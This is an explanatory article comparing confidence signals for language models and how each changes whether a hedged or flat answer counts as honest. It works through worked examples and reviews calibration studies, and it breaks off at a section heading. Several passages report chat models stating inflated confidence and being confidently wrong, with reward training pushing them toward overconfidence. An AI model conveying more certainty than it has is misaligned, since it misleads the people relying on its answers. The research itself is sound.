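# How the choice of confidence signal changes whether a language model's statement counts as honest

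## Honesty as a match between words and a confidence signal

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. It can state a false answer in the same assured tone as a true one, and a reader who has only the text cannot tell them apart. Many researchers therefore want an answer's wording to show how confident the model is, with a flat statement when it is confident and a "probably" or "I think" when it is not. They usually call this property honesty.

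Testing whether a model's words match its confidence requires measuring that confidence, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead use confidence signals, which are measurements they treat as showing how sure a model is of an answer. The four common signals are token probability, sampling agreement, stated confidence and probe readout. They often give different results, so the same sentence can match the model's confidence on one signal and contradict it on another.

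### Four readings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model answers "St. Louis". Chicago is the tempting wrong answer because the Games were first awarded to it. The example and its numbers are invented.

Token probability comes straight from the model's output scores. If the model writes "St. Louis" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, each given all the text before it, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.99. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. This signal can be computed from one answer with no further questions, but it measures the probability of a particular string of words, not of the fact they state. If the model puts "St. Louis" in a ten-token sentence and each token has a probability of 0.95, the product falls to 0.60, although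 the model may be no less sure of the city. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* that tokens with no bearing on the meaning can dominate the probability of a free-form answer. The wording of the prompt can also change it.

To measure sampling agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question again, perhaps 20 times, and lets it pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If 18 of the new answers give St. Louis and two give Chicago, agreement is 18/20, or 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.07 because there are so few samples. The figure also depends on what counts as agreeing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, take one minus the share of new answers that contradict the original. They rejected a stricter test, under which two answers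 agree only if each implies the other, because models often add or drop detail. If the 20 answers were 14 of "St. Louis", four of "a city in Missouri" and two of "Chicago", their measure would still give 0.90, while the stricter test would give 0.70.

One answer can have a token probability of 0.99 and an agreement of 0.90 because, in practice, the two figures are measured under different conditions. The token probability may cover only the words "St. Louis" after the model has already written "The 1904 Games took place in", while each new sample starts without those words and may open with a remark about Chicago's bid. If both figures came from the same prompt and the same opening words, they would rarely differ so much, because an answer with a probability of 0.99 would be missing from two or more of 20 samples less than 2% of the time.

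Stated confidence comes from asking the model, after it answers, how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. A reply of 75 becomes 0.75. The model generates this reply as it does any other text, so the number need not match the other confidence signals. Ni and colleagues describe models as often overconfident in such replies.

A probe readout requires training. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A researcher collects hidden states for many questions, marks which answers were right, and fits a small classifier that predicts the mark from the numbers. For a new question, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses a logistic function to convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of −0.2 gives 0.45. Ni and colleagues attach a linear readout to a model's final layer and add small trainable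 modules inside the model. They use the hidden state at the last token of the question, so the readout gives a confidence value before the model writes any of its answer.

What a probe measures depends on what it was trained to predict. Ni and colleagues first train their probe to predict sampling agreement on more than 560,000 questions, then adjust it with as few as 1,000 answers labeled for correctness. Its output estimates agreement after the first stage and the chance of a correct answer after the second. A probe fitted to correctness gives an outside estimate drawn from the model's internals, and one can fairly dispute whether that estimate is the model's own confidence.

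### Two uses of "honest"

Researchers use "honesty" for two different comparisons. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected definitions that range from not stating what one does not believe to a broad term that covers truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. They defined an honest model as one that recognizes what it knows and does not know, and expresses its knowledge faithfully.

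Ni and colleagues treat honesty as calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. If a model reports 80% confidence, its answer should have an 80% chance of being right, which anyone with an answer key can check.

Other researchers use honesty to mean faithfulness, which is how closely a model's expressed confidence matches its own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Expressed confidence is the certainty a statement conveys, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty and distinguish matching the external world from matching the model's internal state. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar distinction for beliefs rather than confidence. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with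 its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Some definitions combine the two comparisons. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state what models believe and what is factually accurate, but a model that firmly believes a falsehood cannot do both.

Calibration has its own standard measures, and two of them recur wherever researchers compare signals. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

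ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose a signal gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives another five a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A lower ECE is better. The result changes with the width of the confidence groups, a weakness that Li and colleagues mention.

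AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The same ten answers contain six correct and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71, compared with an average of 0.5 for confidence assigned at random.

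A signal can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a score that is 0.6 for every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. On the ten answers above, that score would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A signal that gave every right answer 0.3 and every wrong answer 0.1 would have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but an ECE of 0.46. Most published AUROC values for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding its less confident answers to reduce the error rate to 5% would also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

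That drawback is one of their reasons for preferring faithfulness as a goal. Yona and colleagues had already given two others in 2024. If a model's confidence is no higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, calibration requires it to hedge them all equally, which makes the hedges useless. They also describe a model that has absorbed conspiracy theories from its training text and is highly confident in a falsehood. A calibrated hedge on that falsehood would misrepresent the model's own confidence. One objection is that people who ask questions want the right answer and have little use for an accurate report of misplaced certainty. The 2026 paper partly accepts this, conceding that confident errors, which it calls honest mistakes, would remain and that only more knowledge can remove them.

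Yona and colleagues mainly argue that faithfulness is feasible. A model only has to detect its confidence of 0.6, which is computable from its own weights, and pick a suitable hedge. It doesn't have to determine whether the 0.6 corresponds to truth. This argument assumes there is one such number. The St. Louis example has four, from 0.45 to 0.99, and three of them require nothing beyond the model itself. Yona and colleagues choose one by defining "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. This signal, sampling agreement, is a sensible choice with a clear meaning for users, though not the only possible one. Calibration offers a way to check such choices, since one can score every signal against the answer key and keep the best. Faithfulness has no answer key apart from the signal, so changing the signal changes what the words have to match.

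### From the gap to a verdict

Yona and colleagues turned faithfulness into a formula in 2024, and used it to show that Gemini and GPT models mostly answer decisively whatever their sampling agreement. They split a response into its separate assertions. Each assertion has a decisiveness, which is its expressed confidence as judged from wording alone, and a confidence, both between 0 and 1. Then, for a response with n assertions:

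faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

One of their examples is a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds, with "I think" and "I'm not sure", that he was born in 1961. If the flat assertion has decisiveness 1.0 and confidence 1.0, and the hedged one has decisiveness 0.55 and confidence 0.95, the gaps are 0 and 0.40. Their average is 0.20, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.80. Needless hedging and missing hedging lower the score equally because the formula takes absolute values. Because it also averages the gaps, a reply with several well-matched assertions can score high even if it includes one whose decisiveness is far from its confidence.

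The signed gap for a single statement is its expressed confidence minus the value of the chosen signal. The statement is honest if this gap is between −0.15 and +0.15 inclusive, which is the same as a faithfulness of at least 0.85. It overclaims if the gap is above +0.15, meaning it expresses more confidence than the signal shows, and underclaims if the gap is below −0.15.

The tolerance of 0.15 is illustrative and does not come from a study. It is somewhat reasonable because sampling agreement measured with 20 samples has an error of about 0.07 at 0.90 and more near 0.50, and because people's readings of a word such as "probably" differ by about 13 points. A tighter or looser tolerance would change many verdicts.

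In the St. Louis example, the model could have answered "It is probably St. Louis", which has an expressed confidence of 0.70, or "It is St. Louis", which has 1.0. The table compares both values with the four constructed readings.

| Signal | Reading | "It is probably X" (0.70) | "It is X" (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.99 | −0.29, underclaiming | +0.01, honest |
| Sampling agreement | 0.90 | −0.20, underclaiming | +0.10, honest |
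| Stated confidence | 0.75 | −0.05, honest | +0.25, overclaiming |
| Probe readout | 0.45 | +0.25, overclaiming | +0.55, overclaiming |

The flat sentence is honest on token probability and sampling agreement, and overclaims on the other two signals. The hedged sentence underclaims on token probability and sampling agreement, overclaims on the probe readout, and is honest on the fourth signal. No signal makes both sentences honest. With a tolerance of 0.30, the hedged sentence would be honest on all four signals. With a tolerance of 0.05, the flat sentence would be honest only on token probability.

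These verdicts don't depend on which city hosted the Games, and none shows an intent to deceive. Deception involves an aim, and a gap between two numbers is not evidence of one. Unwarranted certainty can have ordinary causes. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues mentions two: models learn from authoritative internet text that seldom expresses doubt, and later training to follow instructions tends to make them more overconfident.

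### Turning words into numbers

Applying the rule requires a number for "probably", which usually comes from human ratings. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces results from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which the median reading was 70% for "probably" and "likely", 95% for "almost certain" and 60% for "better than even". The spread around "probably" was 12.9 points. Duan and colleagues pooled older studies from psychology and decision science into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Their values were 0.682 for "probable", 0.655 for "likely" and 0.630 for "I think it's". Replacing 0.70 with any of these values would not change the verdicts on the hedged St. Louis sentence.

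The verdict on the flat sentence, "It is St. Louis", is less secure. The sentence gets a value of 1.0 by the convention that an answer without a hedge is fully decisive, but "I know it's" gets only 0.90 in the pooled table. If readers take the flat sentence to be only as strong as that, its gap to the stated confidence of 0.75 shrinks from 0.25 to exactly 0.15, and the verdict changes from overclaiming to honest.

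How people read an uncertainty expression also depends on what they already believe about the statement. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) therefore used 14 uncertainty expressions attached to 60 statements that nobody could verify. The 94 participants gave numbers for the expressions to reflect the speaker's belief rather than their own.

Most experiments produce too many answers for people to rate, so a second language model scores them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes instructions for one such judge to extract each assertion and rate from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be true, using only the answer and paying special attention to hedges. To check their own judge, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 model answers to include a hedge and found that the judge's scores generally agreed with the Fagen-Ulmschneider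 survey. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the correlation between the judge and human raters on short answers was 0.884.

A good average correlation does not rule out errors on particular words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability words, and compared the answers with a benchmark that draws on 20 studies of human readers. The models ranked the words as people do and matched their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers than people for nearly all the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People split on this word, with one group reading it as near zero and another as near fifty.

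A difference of that size can change the verdict. Suppose a model answers "It is possibly X" and its sampling agreement is 0.60. At the models' average reading of 0.51, the gap is −0.09 and the sentence counts as honest. At the human benchmark of 0.37, the gap is −0.23 and the sentence underclaims. In the pooled human table of Duan and colleagues, the value for "possible" is 0.464, which makes the sentence honest, so the two human benchmarks also disagree.

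Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate query asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was off by 27 points, which is worse than the 25 points a model would be off by if it answered 50 every time. A model like that may not have a stable number in mind for each hedge it uses.

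Duan and colleagues measured hedges without human readers by fitting a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted whether answers containing the phrase were right. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on science exam questions, the fitted value of "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the fitted value of "likely" was 0.000, compared with 0.655. If the St. Louis answer had read "It is very likely St. Louis", the human value would make it honest on three of the four signals and an overclaim on the probe readout. The fitted value would make it an underclaim on those three signals and honest on the probe readout.

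These fitted values are weak evidence about what the words convey, since no reader takes "likely" to mean "certainly not". They come from a few hundred training questions per dataset, and three different phrases share the value 0.355, which suggests a coarse fit. More importantly, they describe how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase, so a faithfulness test that relied on them would test calibration instead.

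Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, assigned each hedge a value based on the model's own usage, namely the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which that model uses it. A model might say "perhaps" where people would say "surely", but the word would still carry information if the model used it consistently. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets. Within one dataset, the values held up fairly well. For GPT-5, the agreement of a new sentence differed from the value of its hedge by 0.11 on average. When they applied the values to another dataset, the difference grew to 0.26, well beyond a tolerance of 0.15. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but every model's hedges had values within a narrow range.

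This mapping also settles the choice of signal in advance. If a hedge's value is defined as the average sampling agreement behind it, the hedge will match sampling agreement on average, regardless of the other three signals. Human readings avoid this problem, and they describe what a statement conveys to its reader, which is what expressed confidence means. That is a good reason to use them, with 0.70 for "probably", even though the human benchmarks differ and a particular reader may have another number in mind.

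## Chat models trained on human feedback: stated probability against answer probability

Real chat models can give readings as far apart as the invented ones for St. Louis, partly because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this stage can worsen the calibration of the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the probability a chat model states when asked is a better guide than the probability it assigns to its answer.

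### Five chat models in 2023

The study tested two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo (which then ran ChatGPT) and GPT-4, two Anthropic models, Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. It used 1,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

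Their baseline was what they called the conditional probability of an answer. The closed models didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the share in the largest group. This measures sampling agreement, and they used the same method for Llama-2. They used token probabilities only to compare Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF, and the RLHF version was generally worse calibrated.

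Ten samples give a coarse estimate of an answer's probability, although a check with 20 samples on gpt-3.5-turbo did not meaningfully improve calibration. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. For the Claude models, Tian and colleagues kept the default setting, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.75, it is the only candidate, so all ten answers will contain it at that point.

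The prompts asked for stated confidence in several ways. The simplest asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in a single reply. Another asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer. A third asked for the answer in one turn and the probability in the next. A fourth replaced the number with a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".

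The table shows the expected calibration error on SciQ for three of these methods.

| Model | Agreement among ten answers | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

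For gpt-3.5-turbo, one stated probability had barely lower calibration error (ECE) than sampling agreement (0.234 against 0.256), and most of the improvement came from requesting four guesses. Tian and colleagues based that request on a finding from psychology that people are less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong. On TriviaQA, one stated probability was enough to cut the error from 0.140 to 0.068. On TruthfulQA, all the methods in the table did badly, with errors of 0.451 for sampling agreement, 0.389 for one guess and 0.203 for four. Their definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so these figures are safer to compare with each other than with those of other papers.

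There were exceptions. Claude 1's single stated probability was worse than its sampling agreement on SciQ, and slightly worse on TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432). Claude 2's was also worse on SciQ, though its four-guess version had the lowest error in the table. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated probabilities had a lower ECE on all three question sets, but on TriviaQA and SciQ they were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Ranking was measured by the area under a curve of accuracy as more answers are kept, starting with the most confident. On TriviaQA, this area was 0.865 for sampling agreement and 0.793 for one stated probability.

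The two-turn prompt comes closest to the usual meaning of stated confidence, since it asks the model how sure it is after it has answered. On SciQ it gave gpt-3.5-turbo an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.340, the worst of all the methods. "Stated probability beats answer probability" is therefore too broad a summary of the paper. Its stronger result is that the best prompts for a stated probability gave a lower ECE than sampling agreement in most of the models, often by half or more.

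### Why reward training concentrates probability on one answer

*Express Your Doubts*, a position paper by Wagner and Abend (2026), offers an explanation that distinguishes two tasks. In distribution estimation, a model learns how often each outcome occurs. In response prediction, it has to give one answer, and only the quality of that answer counts. A model that is ideal for one task gives the wrong probabilities for the other.

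Their example is a coin that favors heads. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time (a figure added here for illustration), and let q be the probability that a model writes "heads" when asked about the next toss.

The first training stage, pretraining, is distribution estimation. It penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the training text reports every toss accurately, the average penalty is:

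−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If a coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, a model that gives heads probability q has the lowest expected log loss at q = 0.7, the frequency in the data. The loss there is 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the model gives only 1% probability to tails, which come up on 30% of tosses.

Reward training scores each answer separately. If a correct call earns 1 and a wrong call earns 0, the average reward is:

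0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward increases with q, the probability that the model says "heads", up to q = 1. A model that says "heads" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that always says "heads" earns 0.70. The reward doesn't encourage the model to say "tails" 30% of the time, because each "tails" has a lower expected reward than "heads".

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps q below 1. The common form of this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) multiplied by a weight β. The odds of "heads" against "tails" that maximize reward minus this penalty are (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × exp(0.4 ÷ β). A heavy penalty of β = 1 gives q = 0.78, while β = 0.2 gives 0.95 and β = 0.1 gives 0.99. At 0.99, ten sampled answers will usually all be "heads", although a model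 with perfect knowledge of the coin would still put heads at 70%.

Real reward models score helpfulness and style as well as correctness, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. That direction doesn't depend on the details, because any reward for individual answers favors the answer with the highest expected score.

Pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem, because a model that completes text reproduces what people write, which can differ from what happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models favor "heads" even when the prompt says the coin is fair, and another that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

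They recommend asking for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the most accurate reply to "What is the probability of heads?" is "70%", so training for accuracy favors that reply. Developers can also reward such replies directly. If the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), a reply of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a reply of 1.00. The stated probability can therefore stay at 0.70 even if the model always gives the same answer to "Heads or tails?"

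This argument depends on the model having a good estimate to report. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to flaws in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which more training can reduce. Correcting answer probabilities would require changing the training data or the objective.

Wagner and Abend also apply the argument to Yona and colleagues' 2024 faithfulness test. Suppose two models each give the same date every time they are asked when a particular economist was born. One states it flatly and the other adds "I think" and "not sure". Sampling agreement is equal for both, so by that signal the second model hedges needlessly. They reply that the date may simply be each model's best guess. The hedge describes the chance that the guess is right, which repeated sampling doesn't measure.

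This is a strong objection to treating sampling agreement as the probability of being right. It is weaker against Yona and colleagues' definition, in which confidence means the model would repeat its answer. By that definition, the second model's hedge is wrong. The dispute is about what a hedge means, and ordinary usage favors Wagner and Abend. Someone who hears "I'm not sure he was born in 1958" takes it to mean that the date may be wrong, not that the speaker might give a different date if asked again.

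However, the argument doesn't show that existing models state accurate probabilities. Reward training also shapes the numbers a model states. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, training can push "70%" up to "95%", and only a reward that compares the number with the outcome would push it back. So the case for stated probability depends on how developers trained the model and has to be checked by experiment.

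### What happens to the verdicts

Suppose a chat model gives the same answer to a science question in all ten samples but states a probability of 70% when asked. If sampling agreement is the confidence signal, "It is X" is honest, with a gap of 0, and "It is probably X" underclaims, with a gap of −0.30. If stated confidence is the signal, "It is X" overclaims, with a gap of +0.30, and "It is probably X" is honest.

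The verdict on the hedged sentence is a little less certain than it appears, because a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will still give it all ten times in about 11% of such tests. If the true rate were 0.80, the gap for "probably" would be −0.10 and the hedge would be honest on both signals. Ten identical answers are even weaker evidence with the Claude setting described above, because a token with a probability of 0.75 would be chosen every time.

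Picking the better-calibrated signal would help readers judge how likely an answer is to be right, but it wouldn't show whether the wording is faithful, because stated probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still differ from the model's other signals.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 70% confidence each time. On 50 of them, all ten of its sampled answers agree, and it gets 45 right. On the other 50, only half of the sampled answers agree, and it gets 25 right. Stated confidence has an ECE of 0, because 70 of the 100 answers are right, while sampling agreement has an ECE of 0.05. If the model words each answer as "It is probably X", with "probably" meaning 70%, every answer is honest when judged by stated confidence. When judged by sampling agreement, none is honest, because 50 answers underclaim by 0.30 and 50 overclaim by 0.20.

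Rescaling confidence values can reduce calibration error without changing the model or its replies. Tian and colleagues fitted a single adjustment to each method's confidence values, using a fifth of the questions at a time. On SciQ, this reduced the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo's one-guess probability from 0.234 to 0.084. Fitting values to the confidence phrases reduced their ECE from 0.166 to 0.064. Such adjustments are useful for predicting errors, but they cannot make a model's statements more faithful to any signal inside it.

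### Two answers from GPT-4

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared token probability with stated confidence on individual answers. They gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and divided the probability of the letter it chose by the total for all the options. They then asked how certain it was, giving it six replies to choose from, ranging from "very certain" (1.0) to "very uncertain" (0).

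One question asked what wolves use to warn other wolves. GPT-4 chose "discreet shouting" with a token probability of 0.98, then rated the answer "very uncertain". Another question asked what can prevent injury by forming protective plates over the ends of the fingers. GPT-4 chose "keratin" with a token probability of 0.64, then rated the answer "very certain". The table shows whether each answer would count as honest if GPT-4 had stated it in a sentence.

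| Answer | Signal | Reading | "It is X" (1.00) | "It is probably X" (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet shouting | Token probability | 0.98 | +0.02, honest | −0.28, underclaiming |
| Discreet shouting | Stated confidence | 0.00 | +1.00, overclaiming | +0.70, overclaiming |
| Keratin | Token probability | 0.64 | +0.36, overclaiming | +0.06, honest |
| Keratin | Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.00, honest | −0.30, underclaiming |

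Under each signal, one of the flat wolf and keratin answers counts as honest and the other does not. No wording of the wolf answer could count as honest under both signals, because their readings are 0.98 apart and the tolerance covers at most 0.30.

The two readings may conflict less than they appear to. Token probability here measures how strongly GPT-4 prefers one option over the others on the list. A strange answer can be clearly the best of a poor set and still deserve little trust, as may have happened with "discreet shouting". The certainty question also described the answer as coming from "a language model" and asked how certain GPT-4 was of that model's answer, a wording meant to reduce bias toward its own output. GPT-4's reply to the wolf question was inconsistent, since it gave the letter for "not certain" with the words "very uncertain", but a reading of 0.20 instead of 0 would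 leave the verdicts unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues picked these items to illustrate types of mismatch, so they don't show how often mismatches occur. Across five question sets, the rank correlation between GPT-4's token probabilities and its stated certainty ranged from 0.35 to 0.47, the strongest of the six models they tested. For the original GPT-3, which had no RLHF, the correlation was close to zero.

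### Token probability against "certain" and "uncertain"

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), the group behind the probe described earlier, asked about honesty in the title of their paper, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, and tested it as calibration.

They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5 questions from Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches. The prompt asked each model to answer and then add "certain" or "uncertain". For token probability, they averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted answers above a cutoff as confident, using the cutoff that worked best on 20% of the questions. They then measured alignment, the share of the remaining answers where the model was confident and right or unconfident and wrong.

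Token probability had higher alignment than the stated words in all four models. For comparison, the first column of figures in the table shows the alignment of a rule that labels every answer "uncertain", calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Model | Always "uncertain" | Stated "certain" or "uncertain" | Token probability with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
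| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 (instruct) | 0.598 | 0.518 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5 (chat) | 0.577 | 0.525 | 0.674 |

The stated words did worse than this crude rule in every model, mainly because the models were confidently wrong so often. For Llama-2, 53% of all answers were both "certain" and wrong. Token probability beat the rule, but only by about two points for the two small open models. That small advantage comes mostly from the cutoff, which labeled 88% of Llama-2's answers and 90% of Mistral's as unconfident. The best cutoff varied greatly between question sets, so a cutoff chosen on one set may fail on another.

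The confidence the models stated in words was only weakly related to their token probabilities on individual answers, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.37 on Natural Questions. When Ni and colleagues sorted the answers by token probability into ten equal groups and compared group averages, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. Averages can therefore hide most of the disagreement that determines whether a single statement counts as honest.

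### Thirty models before and after tuning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in a larger study. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model chose an answer and gave a confidence from 0 to 10. The average correlation between this stated confidence and the answer's token probability, across individual questions, was 0.135.

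Their comparison of base models with instruction-tuned ones, which are further trained to follow requests, tests Wagner and Abend's explanation more directly than the 2023 results did. The average probability of the chosen answer was 0.875 in the tuned models and between 0.57 and 0.60 in the base models. The tuned models were no more accurate, and their token probabilities had an ECE of 0.286, compared with 0.129 to 0.140 for the base models. We would expect this if tuning concentrates probability on a best guess without improving the guess. The evidence isn't clean, because the two groups had different prompts, token probabilities shift with the prompt, and instruction tuning covers more than RLHF.

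Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after tuning, with an ECE of 0.287 for the tuned models and 0.191 for the base models. The tuned models' stated numbers were no better calibrated than their token probabilities. Asking for a probability avoids what makes sampled answers concentrate, but these models still stated inflated numbers.

The distance between stated probability and answer probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.271 in the tuned models and 0.241 in the base models. Both averages exceed the tolerance of 0.15, so a sentence that matches one signal will often fail to match the other. In the larger tuned models, token probabilities cluster near 1 and vary little, which leaves little for a stated number to track.

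Zhang and colleagues reported a contrary result on trivia questions with free-form answers. They sampled five answers per question and replaced token probability with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers' meanings vary. In nine of the ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models they reported, the tuned model's stated confidence followed this signal more closely than the base model's did. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.261 to 0.591. On questions about a passage of text, the correlations were mostly near zero. Tuning may therefore make a model's stated confidence better at ranking its answers, but also too high.

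### Small models on hard questions

In the invented case of ten identical answers, the stated confidence was below the answer probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found the opposite in an audit of five small instruction-tuned models. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Phi, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and it was 25 to 60 points above their token probability.

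Stated confidence had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability in all five models. The gap was smallest in Gemma-3-4B (0.783 against 0.497) and largest in Mistral-7B (0.707 against 0.125). The averages imply a stated confidence of roughly 0.85 to 0.98, so an unhedged answer from one of these models would usually count as honest when judged by stated confidence and as an overclaim when judged by token probability. In the earlier case, the unhedged answer was an overclaim when judged by stated confidence. RLHF doesn't determine which signal will be higher, so we cannot assume that stated probability is the more cautious one.

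The size of the problem depends on the task. On four easier sets, including sentiment and news classification, stated confidence typically had about the same ECE as answer probability, or a lower one. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues got better results in 2023, with larger models and questions that mostly asked for a known fact. Stated confidence may behave differently in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

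Karmakar and Chatterjee also showed that "token probability" can refer to two different numbers. One is the raw probability of the answer letter as the next token, and the other divides that by the total probability of all the valid letters. Across the 125 combinations of model, task and prompt they compared, switching between the two changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. Suppose the chosen letter has a raw probability of 0.30 and all the valid letters together have 0.40, so that dividing gives 0.75. If "probably" means 0.70, "It is probably X" overclaims by 0.40 on the first number and is honest on the second.

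Stated confidence can also be missing. On three of the five tasks, with one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence number that the researchers' software could read. On sentiment classification, it gave a readable number for 0.2% of the questions, so stated confidence would not show whether its other answers were honest.

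## The same answer read under three prompts

A model assigns a probability to an answer only as the continuation of earlier text, so anyone measuring the token probability of "St. Louis" has to choose what comes before it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the probability of a generated text as the only confidence signal that "exists by construction", because researchers must elicit or interpret the others. But that probability depends on the prompt, and published comparisons don't all use the same prompt. In 2024, Ni and colleagues measured token probability with a prompt that also asked the model for "certain" or "uncertain", while Kumar and colleagues used a prompt with just the question and its options.

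Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this choice matters and reviewed 12 earlier studies that compare stated confidence with a signal based on probability or repeated answers. Those studies use 15 methods, but the papers specify the prompt and the position of the answer for only 11. Six of the 11 take the signal from a prompt with no request for confidence, and five from a prompt that includes one.

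### The experiment

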